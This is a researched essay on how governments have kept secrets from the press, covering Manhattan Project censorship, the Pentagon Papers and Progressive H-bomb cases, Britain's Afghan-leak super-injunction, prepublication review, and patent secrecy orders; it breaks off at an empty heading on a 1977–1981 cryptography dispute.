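Groves kept the bomb secret mainly by limiting what his own people knew. His rule was that people should know what their jobs required "and nothing else", and he called this compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Most workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not have told a reporter. Each one signed a pledge of silence, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos.

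Local newspapers needed a different approach because their staff could see the construction. At Hanford, where the project made about 1,200 residents move, Colonel Franklin Matthias made a deal with the editors that they would print nothing about the site and he would give them the news as soon as it became public. Matthias said he kept his promise on the day of the first bombing.

Before the first test, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had four cover stories written. Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, had warned that he couldn't keep the story out of the papers if the bomb blew a corner off the country. The cover stories ranged from a loud explosion that did no damage to one that killed hundreds of people, including leading scientists. After the test, the Army announced that an ammunition dump had exploded.

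Reporters in New Mexico started interviewing witnesses anyway. One AP story quoted a blind woman, many miles away, who had asked about the brilliant light. Two of Groves's officers wanted the Office to suppress such stories, but the censors argued that silence about a supposedly ordinary accident would look suspicious. The stories ran all over New Mexico, but East Coast papers ignored them.

### William Laurence and the official account

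Laurence, the Times reporter, wrote the four statements. Groves had first wanted Lockhart, who said he could not be spared and recommended Laurence. The censors had twice refused to clear Laurence's stories about uranium-235, and his editor had told them that he would "commit suicide" if another paper published first. In the spring of 1945 the Times gave Laurence leave to work for the project. He toured its secret sites and witnessed the test, knowing that the statement for the worst outcome would have reported his own death.

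Other reporters learned of the bomb from a White House press release, according to *The Press, The State & The Bomb* (2018). The release called Hiroshima "an important Japanese Army base", but the crew had aimed at the center of a city of 300,000 people, and the base on the outskirts escaped much of the damage, according to PBS's *Bombshell*. The first detailed coverage drew on further releases that Laurence had written. Readers across the country therefore got their information from one journalist, who had seen the project only because the Army let him in.

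Officials also thought that releasing selected facts would make the remaining secrets easier to keep, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Groves commissioned Smyth to write a scientific history for the same purpose. Price's office lifted its restrictions on August 6, but still asked editors not to report how the project had designed, assembled and detonated the bomb. Its press division handled nearly fifty inquiries in the next twelve hours and cleared almost every story.

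### Radiation after Hiroshima

Officials were less open about what the bomb did to people. In early September the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett got into Hiroshima and wrote in London's *Daily Express* that people uninjured by the blast were still dying of an "atomic plague". American officials scoffed and accused him of falling for Japanese propaganda, according to a critical article in Common Dreams (2004). General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, ordered Burchett expelled but later withdrew the order. Burchett's camera, with his pictures of the city, disappeared while he was in the hospital.

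Another correspondent, George Weller, reached Nagasaki and sent his reports through MacArthur's censors, but his newspaper never received them. He later said of the censors, "They won." Four days after Burchett's article appeared, Groves tried to rebut it by inviting selected reporters to the New Mexico test site. Laurence was one of them, and his story in the Times treated the Japanese accounts of radiation deaths as propaganda.

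The occupation authorities imposed a compulsory press code on Japan. In testimony printed in Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Tatsuichiro Akizuki, a doctor in Nagasaki, said the code was meant to keep the peace, protect military security and guard the secrets of the bomb. He added that the Americans feared criticism if the world learned how cruel the weapon was. The code lasted for years, and in May 1948 censors banned an editorial on nuclear power in the *Mainichi Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest papers, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center.

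The military reason for censoring reports of sick survivors was much weaker than the reason for wartime secrecy about uranium, because the reports would have done very little to help another country build a bomb. They could, however, have greatly changed what people thought of the United States for using one.

### Secret from whom?

Price called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network. McDaniel quotes him as saying that all he could do about the greatest story of any age was "pray nobody would print it".

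According to History News Network, Wellerstein thinks the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. But the general public had almost no information about it, and project officials told Congress as little as they could and hid the spending.

The Soviet government had much better information about the bomb than American voters and most members of Congress, who had no source inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, both worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to Moscow. Investigators opened about a hundred suspected espionage cases during the war but caught neither man. The spies' information helped the Soviet Union develop the bomb it tested in 1949. Press censorship could not have stopped them, because they took their information directly from the project.

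The silence may have worked better against Germany and Japan. Wellerstein finds little sign that either country acted on the clues in the American press, but he attributes this partly to luck, since a careful reader could have pieced some of them together. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that fission research had vanished from Western journals, concluded that it had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program.

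The press request kept the bomb secret from Americans far more effectively than from the Soviet Union. It may still have been justified, because Germany was the enemy that mattered most in 1943, and nobody in Washington could be sure how far the Germans had got with their own bomb. But the secrecy also meant that the public had no say in whether to build the weapon or use it on a city.

It is hard to know how much of this would apply in peacetime. According to the official history, people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men". Editors shared those feelings and could expect to print the story when the war ended. Secrecy around a peacetime project might have no end date, and many journalists might doubt that there was an emergency.

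In the last days of the war, the Army and the White House asked whether Price would have journalists keep censoring themselves about the bomb after his office closed. He refused, because he wanted to end censorship as soon as it did more harm than good. A year later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear weapons information secret by law.

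## Court orders to stop publication and the Pentagon Papers case

The US government first asked a judge to stop a newspaper from printing a secret in June 1971, when Richard Nixon's administration sued The New York Times over a classified history of the Vietnam War. It had not done so even during the Second World War. The government lost, which is a large part of why American officials who want to keep a story out of print usually have to persuade the editor.

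### Near v. Minnesota and the troopship exception

The Supreme Court had set out the basic rule forty years earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet, had accused local officials of letting a "Jewish gangster" run gambling and bootlegging in the city. A county attorney sued under a Minnesota law, and a judge permanently barred the publishers from putting out any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the "chief purpose" of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication. The state could still punish a publisher afterward for printing something unlawful.

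Hughes allowed for exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a government's power in wartime to stop a newspaper from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The case did not involve military secrets, so this remark was dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it and it does not bind later courts. But the Court said little more on the subject for forty years, so both sides had to argue from it in 1971.

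The troopship example is persuasive because the danger is specific. An enemy who learns when a particular ship will sail could sink it. Even so, a judge would have to predict whether publication would lead to that. *The Pentagon Papers Case* (Rudenstine, 1991) points out that a commander who saw the sailing time in the newspaper might delay the ship or change its course.

### The study and the leak

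The Pentagon Papers were a history of how the United States got into Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, ordered the study in 1967, when he had come to believe the country should negotiate peace. His staff finished it in January 1969. Its 47 volumes ran to about 7,000 pages, and the Defense Department classified it Top Secret and made only fifteen copies, according to Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*.

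Daniel Ellsberg had written part of the Pentagon Papers. In 1969 he read the whole study at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Pentagon, and began photocopying it. He offered excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, but none would release them. In March 1971 he gave copies to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the New York Times.

The Times worked on the papers in secret for three months. Its outside law firm warned twice that publication would break the espionage laws, and the company's own lawyer told a meeting in April that everyone in the room might have taken part in a felony. The first article appeared on Sunday, June 13. The early installments reported that the United States had carried out secret raids on North Vietnam for months before Congress authorized a wider war in August 1964, and that officials had drafted the authorizing resolution before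 the reported attack used to justify it.

### Fifteen days of silence

Nixon at first wanted to stay out of it, since the study mostly embarrassed his Democratic predecessors. His aide H. R. Haldeman later wrote that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, changed Nixon's mind by telling him that inaction made him look weak. At the Justice Department, neither Robert Mardian, who ran the internal security division, nor William Rehnquist, a future chief justice, had read the study. Mardian wanted a court order partly to gain time to find out how damaging it was, and Rehnquist advised that *Near* left such an order theoretically possible.

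Rudenstine, a law professor who interviewed the officials and obtained sealed court papers, thinks that real security fears drove the Justice Department's advice, although many people assumed that the lawsuit was simply part of Nixon's war on the press. He has good evidence that Mardian held these fears but weaker evidence for Nixon, who approved the suit without reviewing the risks.

The case then moved through the courts very quickly:

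- **June 15.** Judge Murray Gurfein in New York issued a temporary restraining order, which freezes matters until a judge can hear evidence. The Times had printed three installments.
- **June 18.** The Washington Post, which had obtained its own copy, began publishing. Judge Gerhard Gesell in Washington refused to stop it.
- **June 19.** Gurfein refused to grant a longer injunction but kept the Times silent while the government appealed. An appeals court in Washington overruled Gesell by two votes to one and stopped the Post.
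- **June 21.** Gesell held a hearing and again ruled for the Post.
- **June 23.** The full appeals court in Washington backed him, seven to two. The appeals court in New York voted five to three to send the Times case back to Gurfein for more evidence.
- **June 26.** The Supreme Court heard both cases together, on a Saturday morning.
- **June 30.** The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers.

The courts had silenced the Times for fifteen days and the Post for eleven. Judges also stopped *The Boston Globe* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, because Ellsberg had gone into hiding and was sending out more copies. (Kobrick dates the government's suit to June 14, but the complaint is dated June 15.)

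The government's own secrecy weakened its case before Gurfein. Its witnesses would not tell even the government's lawyers which documents were dangerous, because, the Defense Department's counsel said, the information was classified. Gurfein found no proof of a serious threat in what he called "historical documents". He also found that the section of the Espionage Act the government relied on did not cover newspapers, because it punishes anyone who "communicates" defense information without authority but does not mention publishing, as other sections do.

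### Nine opinions and no agreed test

The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled six to three, in an unsigned opinion only a few paragraphs long. The Court said that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying one, but it did not say how heavy the burden was. The justices had no time to agree on a joint explanation, so all nine wrote separately, and the six in the majority gave several different reasons.

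Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that the First Amendment ruled out such orders. Black read the words "Congress shall make no law" literally. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, appearing for the government, had argued to him in court that "no law" obviously did not mean "no law". Douglas added that Congress had never authorized a ban like this one. In 1917 it had voted down a proposal to let the president prohibit publishing defense information during a war or the threat of one.

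William Brennan accepted one very narrow exception, based on the troopship example. The government would have to prove that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. Brennan associated the exception with war but left open whether it also covered information that would set off a nuclear holocaust in peacetime. He applied the same standard to temporary orders, so he thought every restraint in the case had been unconstitutional. Nobody can prove that a future event is inevitable, but Brennan told Rudenstine in 1988 that he had wanted a word that conveyed the heaviest possible burden.

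Lawyers quote Potter Stewart's test most often. He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publishing any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Like Brennan's test, his requires near certainty, but it does not require a war or a danger like that to a troopship at sea.

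Byron White and Stewart joined each other's opinions. White had looked at the most sensitive material and was confident that publishing it would do "substantial damage to public interests", but he still would not allow an injunction, at least without clear authority from Congress. He also warned the newspapers that they could be prosecuted despite winning this case, and that he would readily uphold convictions under some criminal laws even where he would refuse an injunction.

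Thurgood Marshall thought the main issue was whether judges or Congress should make the law, and he hardly discussed the harm publication might do. Congress had passed many criminal statutes to protect secrets, but in 1917 and again in 1957 it had refused to pass broader ones that would have covered what the newspapers were doing. In his view, courts should not give the president a ban that Congress had refused to enact.

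The three dissenters objected first to the speed of the case. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote, with some justification, that "we literally do not know what we are acting on". The forty-seven volumes reached the Supreme Court at about six o'clock on the evening before the argument, and the written arguments arrived less than two hours before the hearing. Rudenstine thinks that only Brennan and White had read any of the volumes before the justices voted. Burger blamed the Times for the rush, because it had spent three months on the papers but opposed giving the courts a few weeks. He also thought that the newspaper had the same duty as a taxi driver to report stolen government documents to the authorities.

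John Marshall Harlan wanted judges to defer to the executive. He thought a court should check that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the secretary of state or defense had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm, but should not then reassess the danger itself. Harry Blackmun agreed with him and wanted courts to weigh the press's broad right to print against the government's narrow right to prevent it. Under Harlan's approach, the government would probably win most cases in which a cabinet secretary was willing to sign a statement that disclosure would do such harm.

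### The votes the government needed

Three justices sided with the government in dissent, leaving it two votes short of a majority. Much of the later argument over the case is about where those two votes could have come from.

The government's surest way to gain the two votes it needed would have been stronger proof of harm. If it had met Brennan's standard, Brennan, Stewart and White would probably all have sided with it, and it would have won six to three. If it had met only Stewart's standard, it could still have won five to four, with Stewart and White joining the dissenters. White's vote is a little less certain because he was also concerned that Congress had not authorized such orders.

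Even without better evidence, the government might have won if a statute had authorized the injunction. Marshall's objection would have lost most of its force, and White had qualified his vote with such a statute in mind. Together with the three dissenters, they would have made a majority. But neither of them promised to uphold such a law, and Stewart wrote only that the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. Brennan would not have changed his vote, because he based his standard on the First Amendment, not on the lack of a statute. With both a statute and convincing proof, the government might have won seven to two, losing only Black and Douglas.

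Sims (1993) argues in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers* that the justices agreed more than they seemed to, and that a court can probably stop publication if the harm meets Stewart's description. The vote count gives this some support, since the government needed to meet roughly Stewart's test to win five votes. Rudenstine thinks the test is stricter, and that the government must identify specific documents, show a threat to life, and establish the highest likelihood that the harm will follow directly and immediately.

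The difference would matter if publishing a secret did grave damage slowly. Suppose a newspaper planned to describe a weapon's design flaw that an enemy would need three years to exploit. Harlan would probably have stopped the story if the defense secretary had personally judged the harm irreparable. Stewart might have thought the damage irreparable but not immediate. Black would have let the newspaper print the story. A judge today could find support for more than one answer in the 1971 opinions, though most of those opinions favor the newspaper.

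In 1979 the government did persuade a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and in that case it could rely on a statute.

### How strong was the evidence of harm?

The courts sealed the government's evidence, so for years nobody outside the case could judge it. The Justice Department released much of it in 1976, and it shows that the government made far more specific claims than most commentators had assumed. Solicitor General Griswold gave the Supreme Court a secret brief listing eleven items whose publication he said would do irreparable damage. The government's filings there cited the Pentagon Papers 65 times, compared with 6 times in Judge Gurfein's district court.

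The National Security Archive, a nonprofit that publishes declassified records, later checked all eleven items against the documents. The results, in the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, are damaging to the government's case. These are four of them:

| Griswold's claim | What the Archive found |
|---|---|
| Insulting remarks about allies in the diplomatic volumes could cost the United States their military support and slow its withdrawal from Vietnam. | Those volumes mention Australia five times, South Korea twice and Thailand once. None of the references is insulting. |
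| The study named CIA agents who were still active in Southeast Asia. | Almost all the CIA officers named were publicly known senior officials. The only clandestine officer had left the agency. |
| Publication would expose military plans that were still in force. | The plans dated from 1961 and involved far too few troops to be of use in 1971. The government soon published them itself. |
| Publication would reveal successes in intercepting enemy communications. | The study's authors were not cleared for such material, and the study contained no intercepted intelligence. |

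Ellsberg had also held back the four diplomatic volumes, because he feared that leaking them would give Nixon an excuse to break off peace talks. The government did not know this and told the courts it was unsure which parts had leaked. The judges agreed to assume that everything had, so they were ruling on a larger disclosure than had taken place.

Rudenstine takes the government's case more seriously. He calls its claims plausible and argues that the newspapers' victory is more impressive because they won against real evidence during a war. The Archive's analyst went through the documents claim by claim, so the Archive is the better guide to what they contained. Rudenstine probably gives a better sense of how the case looked in June 1971, when hardly anyone had read the study and officials were guessing what the Times would print next.

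Griswold came to think the publication had done no harm. In 1971 he had already told the justices that he had no doubt there was "massive over-classification", according to the National Security Archive. In a 1989 Washington Post article headlined "Secrets Not Worth Keeping", he acknowledged that the release had not threatened the government and advised the public to be skeptical of official demands for secrecy (Gerard, *Erwin Griswold*, 2009). Two years later he wrote another article, for the Times, headlined "No Harm Was Done".

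This is striking coming from Griswold, who argued the case, but it proves less than people often claim. He told Rudenstine in 1988 that the press had never published the material he listed in his secret brief. If he was right, the lack of harm shows that the published parts were safe but is little evidence about the rest. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, insisted in 1989 that a dozen or so paragraphs gave away intelligence sources and that newspapers had printed some of them, but nobody can check this because he would not say which paragraphs he meant.

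The edition of the study that the government prepared after the case is better evidence. The government was free to delete whatever it liked, but the National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* shows that it left in some of the passages its lawyers had just described as too dangerous to print.

### A right to print, with no right to the documents

The Court decided only that the government could not stop newspapers from publishing what they already had. It did not give anyone a right to see the study. Marshall wrote that nobody disputed the president's power to classify documents and discipline employees who disclosed them. Stewart thought the executive was responsible for protecting secrets and should do so through its own rules, not by going to court after those rules had failed.

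William Fulbright asked Laird for the study in November 1969, on behalf of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Laird refused, and Fulbright wrote three more times in 1970 without success. A reporter with no source would have had even less chance of getting it. The ruling also didn't require the government to release the diplomatic volumes that Ellsberg had kept back. They stayed secret until 1978, when the government released most of them under the Freedom of Information Act.

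The protection is strong, but it begins only after an insider has taken the risk of handing over the material. If no one leaks a program's secrets, the Pentagon Papers case does not make the program any less secret. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with theft and espionage while the newspapers' case was still before the Supreme Court, although a judge later dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

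White observed that the government seldom learns of a story early enough to go to court. It could do so in 1971 because the Times printed the papers in installments. If a newspaper publishes everything at once, a judge has little left to forbid, and if several newspapers have copies, an order against one achieves very little. Most of the justices, however, did not share Brennan's wish to rule out temporary orders. The Times won but had to stop publishing the papers for fifteen days, which could be a long time if a story concerned something about to happen.

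### Britain's secret injunction

In Britain, where the First Amendment does not apply, judges weigh freedom of expression against other rights, including the right to life. They can also issue what the press calls a super-injunction, an order that forbids people even to mention that it exists.

In 2023 the British government obtained a court order to stop publication about a leak it had caused. In February 2022 someone working for the Ministry of Defence had mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet outside the government. It held the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The ministry found out in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook, and journalists soon heard about the leak too.

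On September 1, 2023, a High Court judge forbade anyone who knew of the leak, not just named newspapers, to reveal it or the order itself. The order was meant to keep the Taliban from learning that the list existed and looking for a copy. Meanwhile the government began secretly bringing some of the people on the list to Britain, a program it later expected to cost about £850 million. Voters did not know about the program, and Parliament could not debate it.

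Another judge, Martin Chamberlain, decided in May 2024 that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal kept it in place. The government changed after that summer's election, and the new defense secretary asked a retired official, Paul Rimmer, to reassess the danger. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban probably already had much of the same information from other sources, and that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target. He also thought the government's secret response might have made the list seem more valuable. His findings removed most of the official case for secrecy, and Chamberlain lifted the order on July 15, 2025, after 683 days.

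The British judges had a harder decision than the American ones in some ways. A list of people whom the Taliban might kill is much more like Hughes's troopship example than a history of the 1960s is, and a court that wrongly allowed publication could not have undone the result. An American judge might well have barred a newspaper from printing the names, but a ban on all mention of the leak for almost two years seems much less likely, since Stewart's test would have required near certainty of immediate harm.

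The secrecy of the order also removed the usual pressure to review it. In 1971 the public knew that a judge had stopped the Times, and members of Congress were complaining within days. In Britain only the few people who knew about the order could challenge it, and Chamberlain wrote that it had created a "scrutiny vacuum". After he lifted it, a narrower order prevented newspapers from reporting for two more days that the spreadsheet had also exposed members of Britain's special forces and intelligence services.

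## Nuclear data, secret patents and former officials' books

The newspapers won the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had never authorized the kind of order the government wanted. Congress had already authorized such orders for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government ask a judge to stop people from revealing how the weapons work, even if they figured it out for themselves. Many former officials must show their books to the government before publishing because they agreed to do so. The government may also order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret.

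### Restricted Data

Unlike the president's classification order, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, does not require expected damage or government control. It defines Restricted Data by subject, as "all data concerning":

- The design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.
- The production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.
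- The use of that material to produce energy.

Data about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy remain Restricted Data until the government declassifies them or removes them from the category. The energy provision would cover much of what a nuclear power company knows if officials had not declassified so much of it.

Read literally, the definition also covers the notes of a physics student who works out a bomb design at home. The government called this idea "classified at birth" in a 1979 brief, which James Goodale, formerly the Times's chief lawyer, quoted in the New York Law Journal. The government said Congress wanted to keep such information from spreading before officials could assess it.

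The Code of Federal Regulations lets the Energy Department classify information that someone produced without a government contract, but only the secretary or deputy secretary can do so, in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not give details. Until one of them signs, it is unclear whether the student's notes are secret, because the statute seems to make them secret already, while the regulation treats their secrecy as something the secretary or deputy must still decide.

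The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* bans disclosure by anyone who has the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers reporters who never signed a secrecy agreement. People who disclose the data intending to injure the United States or help another country can go to prison for life. Those who merely have "reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose face up to ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both. Another section of the act lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure.

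### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had never held a clearance for nuclear weapons work. In 1978 he began researching an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He read encyclopedias and government reports, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed scientists, and deduced what they would not tell him. He said all his information came from unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He wanted to show that an amateur could work out the secret, and that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of decisions about the weapons.

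On February 27, 1979, the magazine's managing editor sent the draft to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and its lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day.

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily blocked publication on March 9 and held a full hearing on March 26. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) shows how a judge can start from the strong presumption against prior restraints and still impose one.

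Warren first asked whether the information was already public. Some of it was, but he found that the article also contained unpublished ideas vital to the bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on American nuclear weapons, said the same in a sworn statement for the government. Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts. He cited the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. That example is awkward for the government, though, because a country that wanted a hydrogen bomb could hire people like Taylor.

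Warren was fairly restrained about the danger at first. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many good scientists. But it might save a medium-sized country from pursuing ideas that led nowhere. Some twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon, and even a short delay could matter.

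The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case. Warren replied that the study in that case was historical, that the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and that a specific statute now applied. The second point describes the 1971 decision poorly, because Justice White expected substantial damage and still voted for the newspapers. The third is much stronger, but Warren had to decide whether a ban on anyone who "communicates, transmits or discloses" data covered a magazine. He held that it did, although Judge Gurfein had read similar words in the Espionage Act the opposite way.

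Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, though a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk" and concluded that publishing the article would be like publishing the sailing dates of a troopship.

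Despite its obvious appeal, this reasoning compares the worst outcomes without accounting for how likely they are. If one outcome is annihilation, even a tiny risk would be enough, and a government could make the same argument about almost any fact concerning nuclear weapons. Warren also becomes more confident in his findings. He first finds that the article "could" help a country move faster, and later that it "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The later finding uses the language of Stewart's 1971 test, but the damage would not be immediate, because a country that still has to build the factories is years away from a bomb.

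Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right about most readers, but Morland argued that anyone could find the secret, and readers could not judge that claim without seeing what he had found.

The Federation of American Scientists, which Warren said had half of America's Nobel laureates as members, urged both sides to settle. Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. Much of the press feared the case would set a bad precedent, and Warren told the magazine it had an obligation to its colleagues. The magazine turned the offer down. The order he then signed covered whatever the secretary of energy, whose department wanted the secrecy, designated as Restricted Data in the article, according to the encyclopedia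 entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*.

### Other people publish the secret

The injunction bound the magazine, its editors and Morland, but several other people repeated his research. In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on weapons design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

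Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy explaining the design as he understood it. He sent copies to several newspapers. The government got a restraining order against one of them, *The Daily Californian* in Berkeley, but on September 16 the *Press Connection*, a small paper in Madison, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. The government did not prosecute anyone.

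The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, had already heard arguments, but it no longer had anything to decide. Its entire decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is the word "dismissed". No higher court has therefore ruled on whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from printing something its own writer worked out. The one judge who reached the question agreed with the government, but his ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

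The lawsuit also gave away information. A foreign weapons designer who read Morland's article without knowing about the case would have had to wonder whether Morland had guessed correctly. Warren stated in his published findings that the article was more accurate than anything else in print and that no public source correctly described the American design. Whenever officials sue over something an outsider has deduced, they have to confirm that it is true.

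### Former officials' books

CIA employees must submit anything they write about intelligence work for prepublication review, even after they leave the agency. Other intelligence agencies and the military have similar systems, though their rules vary. The Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* puts the number of people covered in the millions. The duty to submit lasts for life for those who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence.

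The courts first upheld the CIA's review of former employees' manuscripts in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti had left the CIA in 1969 after fourteen years and was planning a critical book. The agency sued before he had written it. A federal appeals court ruled that his secrecy agreement was enforceable and that he had to submit his manuscript. The CIA could remove only classified information that was not already public, and it had to respond within thirty days.

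Marchetti wrote *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* with John Marks, a former State Department official. The CIA asked for 339 cuts and later reduced its demand to 168. A trial judge found that the agency had proved proper classification for fewer than thirty of those. The publisher released the book in 1974 with blank spaces for the missing passages. The appeals court then overruled the trial judge and held that courts should presume officials had classified information properly. An author who objects to a cut must therefore overcome that presumption, whereas courts presume that a prior restraint on a newspaper is invalid.

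Frank Snepp's case went further, because the government did not claim that his book revealed classified information. Snepp had been a CIA analyst in Saigon and thought the agency had abandoned many of its Vietnamese employees and agents when the city fell in 1975. He published *Decent Interval* in 1977 without submitting it for review, and the government sued him for breaking his agreement.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government without hearing oral argument. It imposed a constructive trust on Snepp's earnings from the book, treating them as the government's property. He lost about $140,000 and had to submit his future writing about the CIA to the agency for review. The majority reasoned that the CIA had placed Snepp in a position of trust, and that an author cannot reliably judge which harmless-looking details might expose a source. It added that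 the agency could impose reasonable limits on its employees even without a written agreement.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect secrets and Snepp had not revealed any. His objection seems right to the extent that the penalty bore no relation to any harm from the book. But the government would struggle to enforce the rule if it had to prove a leak each time, because that might mean identifying the secret in court.

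Five former officials, with lawyers from the Knight Institute and the ACLU, challenged the whole prepublication review system in 2019. They argued that the rules were too vague, that reviews took too long, and that reviewers could favor authors they agreed with. A district judge dismissed the case in April 2020, and the appeals court that had decided *Marchetti* upheld the system on June 23, 2021. Nine media organizations joined the Reporters Committee's brief in *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court refused on May 23, 2022. Authors can still contest particular cuts, but a challenge to the whole system now has little chance in the lower courts.

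The system depends on authors submitting their work in time. In 2020 the government asked a court to block *The Room Where It Happened*, a memoir by John Bolton, Donald Trump's former national security adviser. The judge thought Bolton had probably endangered national security by publishing before the review was finished, but he refused to issue an injunction because the publisher had already shipped hundreds of thousands of copies. The government could still pursue Bolton's earnings, but it dropped that claim a year later.

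For reporters, prepublication review mainly affects whom they can quote. Former officials who want to criticize a secret program under their own names may wait months for permission. Those who talk to a reporter anonymously avoid the wait but risk prosecution.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to people who seek patents. An inventor must normally publish enough detail for a skilled person to build the invention to get a patent, so the Patent Office screens applications and refers sensitive ones to the military and other agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, even if the government didn't fund the work.

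A secrecy order stops the Patent Office from publishing the application or granting the patent. The USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three types: one that mainly controls exports, one that requires the inventor to treat the application as classified material, and a general order for everything else. Anyone who knows of an order and willfully reveals the invention without permission can face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to the law firm Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. That wording could also cover a reporter who knew of an order. An inventor who violates one can also lose the patent rights and any claim to compensation.

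In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal year 2025. That is consistent with the official figure of 6,471 a year earlier, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 45 new orders in 2020 and 356 in 2024, mostly for the Navy and Air Force. Very few orders concern purely private inventions. None of the new orders in 2024 did, and Hansen counts 18 in 2025. The system therefore mostly restricts people who were already working with the government.

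Inventors can hardly know what might trigger a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is secret. The 1971 list included solar generators and inflatable boats. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, compared a heavily redacted American list from 2009 with a British list from 2008. The British government had released its list almost in full, which makes the American redactions hard to justify.

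An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The oldest orders date from the early 1940s, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. Inventors can petition the Patent Office to lift an order, but the office sends the petition to the defense agency for a decision. If that fails, they can appeal to the secretary of commerce. They can also ask for compensation, but they have to prove what the invention would have earned, and the order forbids them to sell it. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

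Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles. After years under secrecy orders, they sued the Air Force in 2014 and raised constitutional objections. The government lifted the orders and settled for $63,000 before a court ruled on those objections. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks officials manage such cases to avoid setting a precedent, according to the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*.

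Their caution makes sense because secrecy orders on private inventors are prior restraints on information the government did not create, and officials impose them without first convincing a judge. Nestor thinks that the act as a whole might survive, since some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the government's heavy burden, but that an individual inventor could have a strong case.

The act's practical weakness is that it depends on a patent application. Someone who doesn't want a patent can ignore the system. An inventor who publishes first has already revealed the idea, and can still apply for an American patent within a year. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 made publishing first more attractive, especially for people who disclose their work abroad.

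### The cryptography dispute, 1977 to 1981

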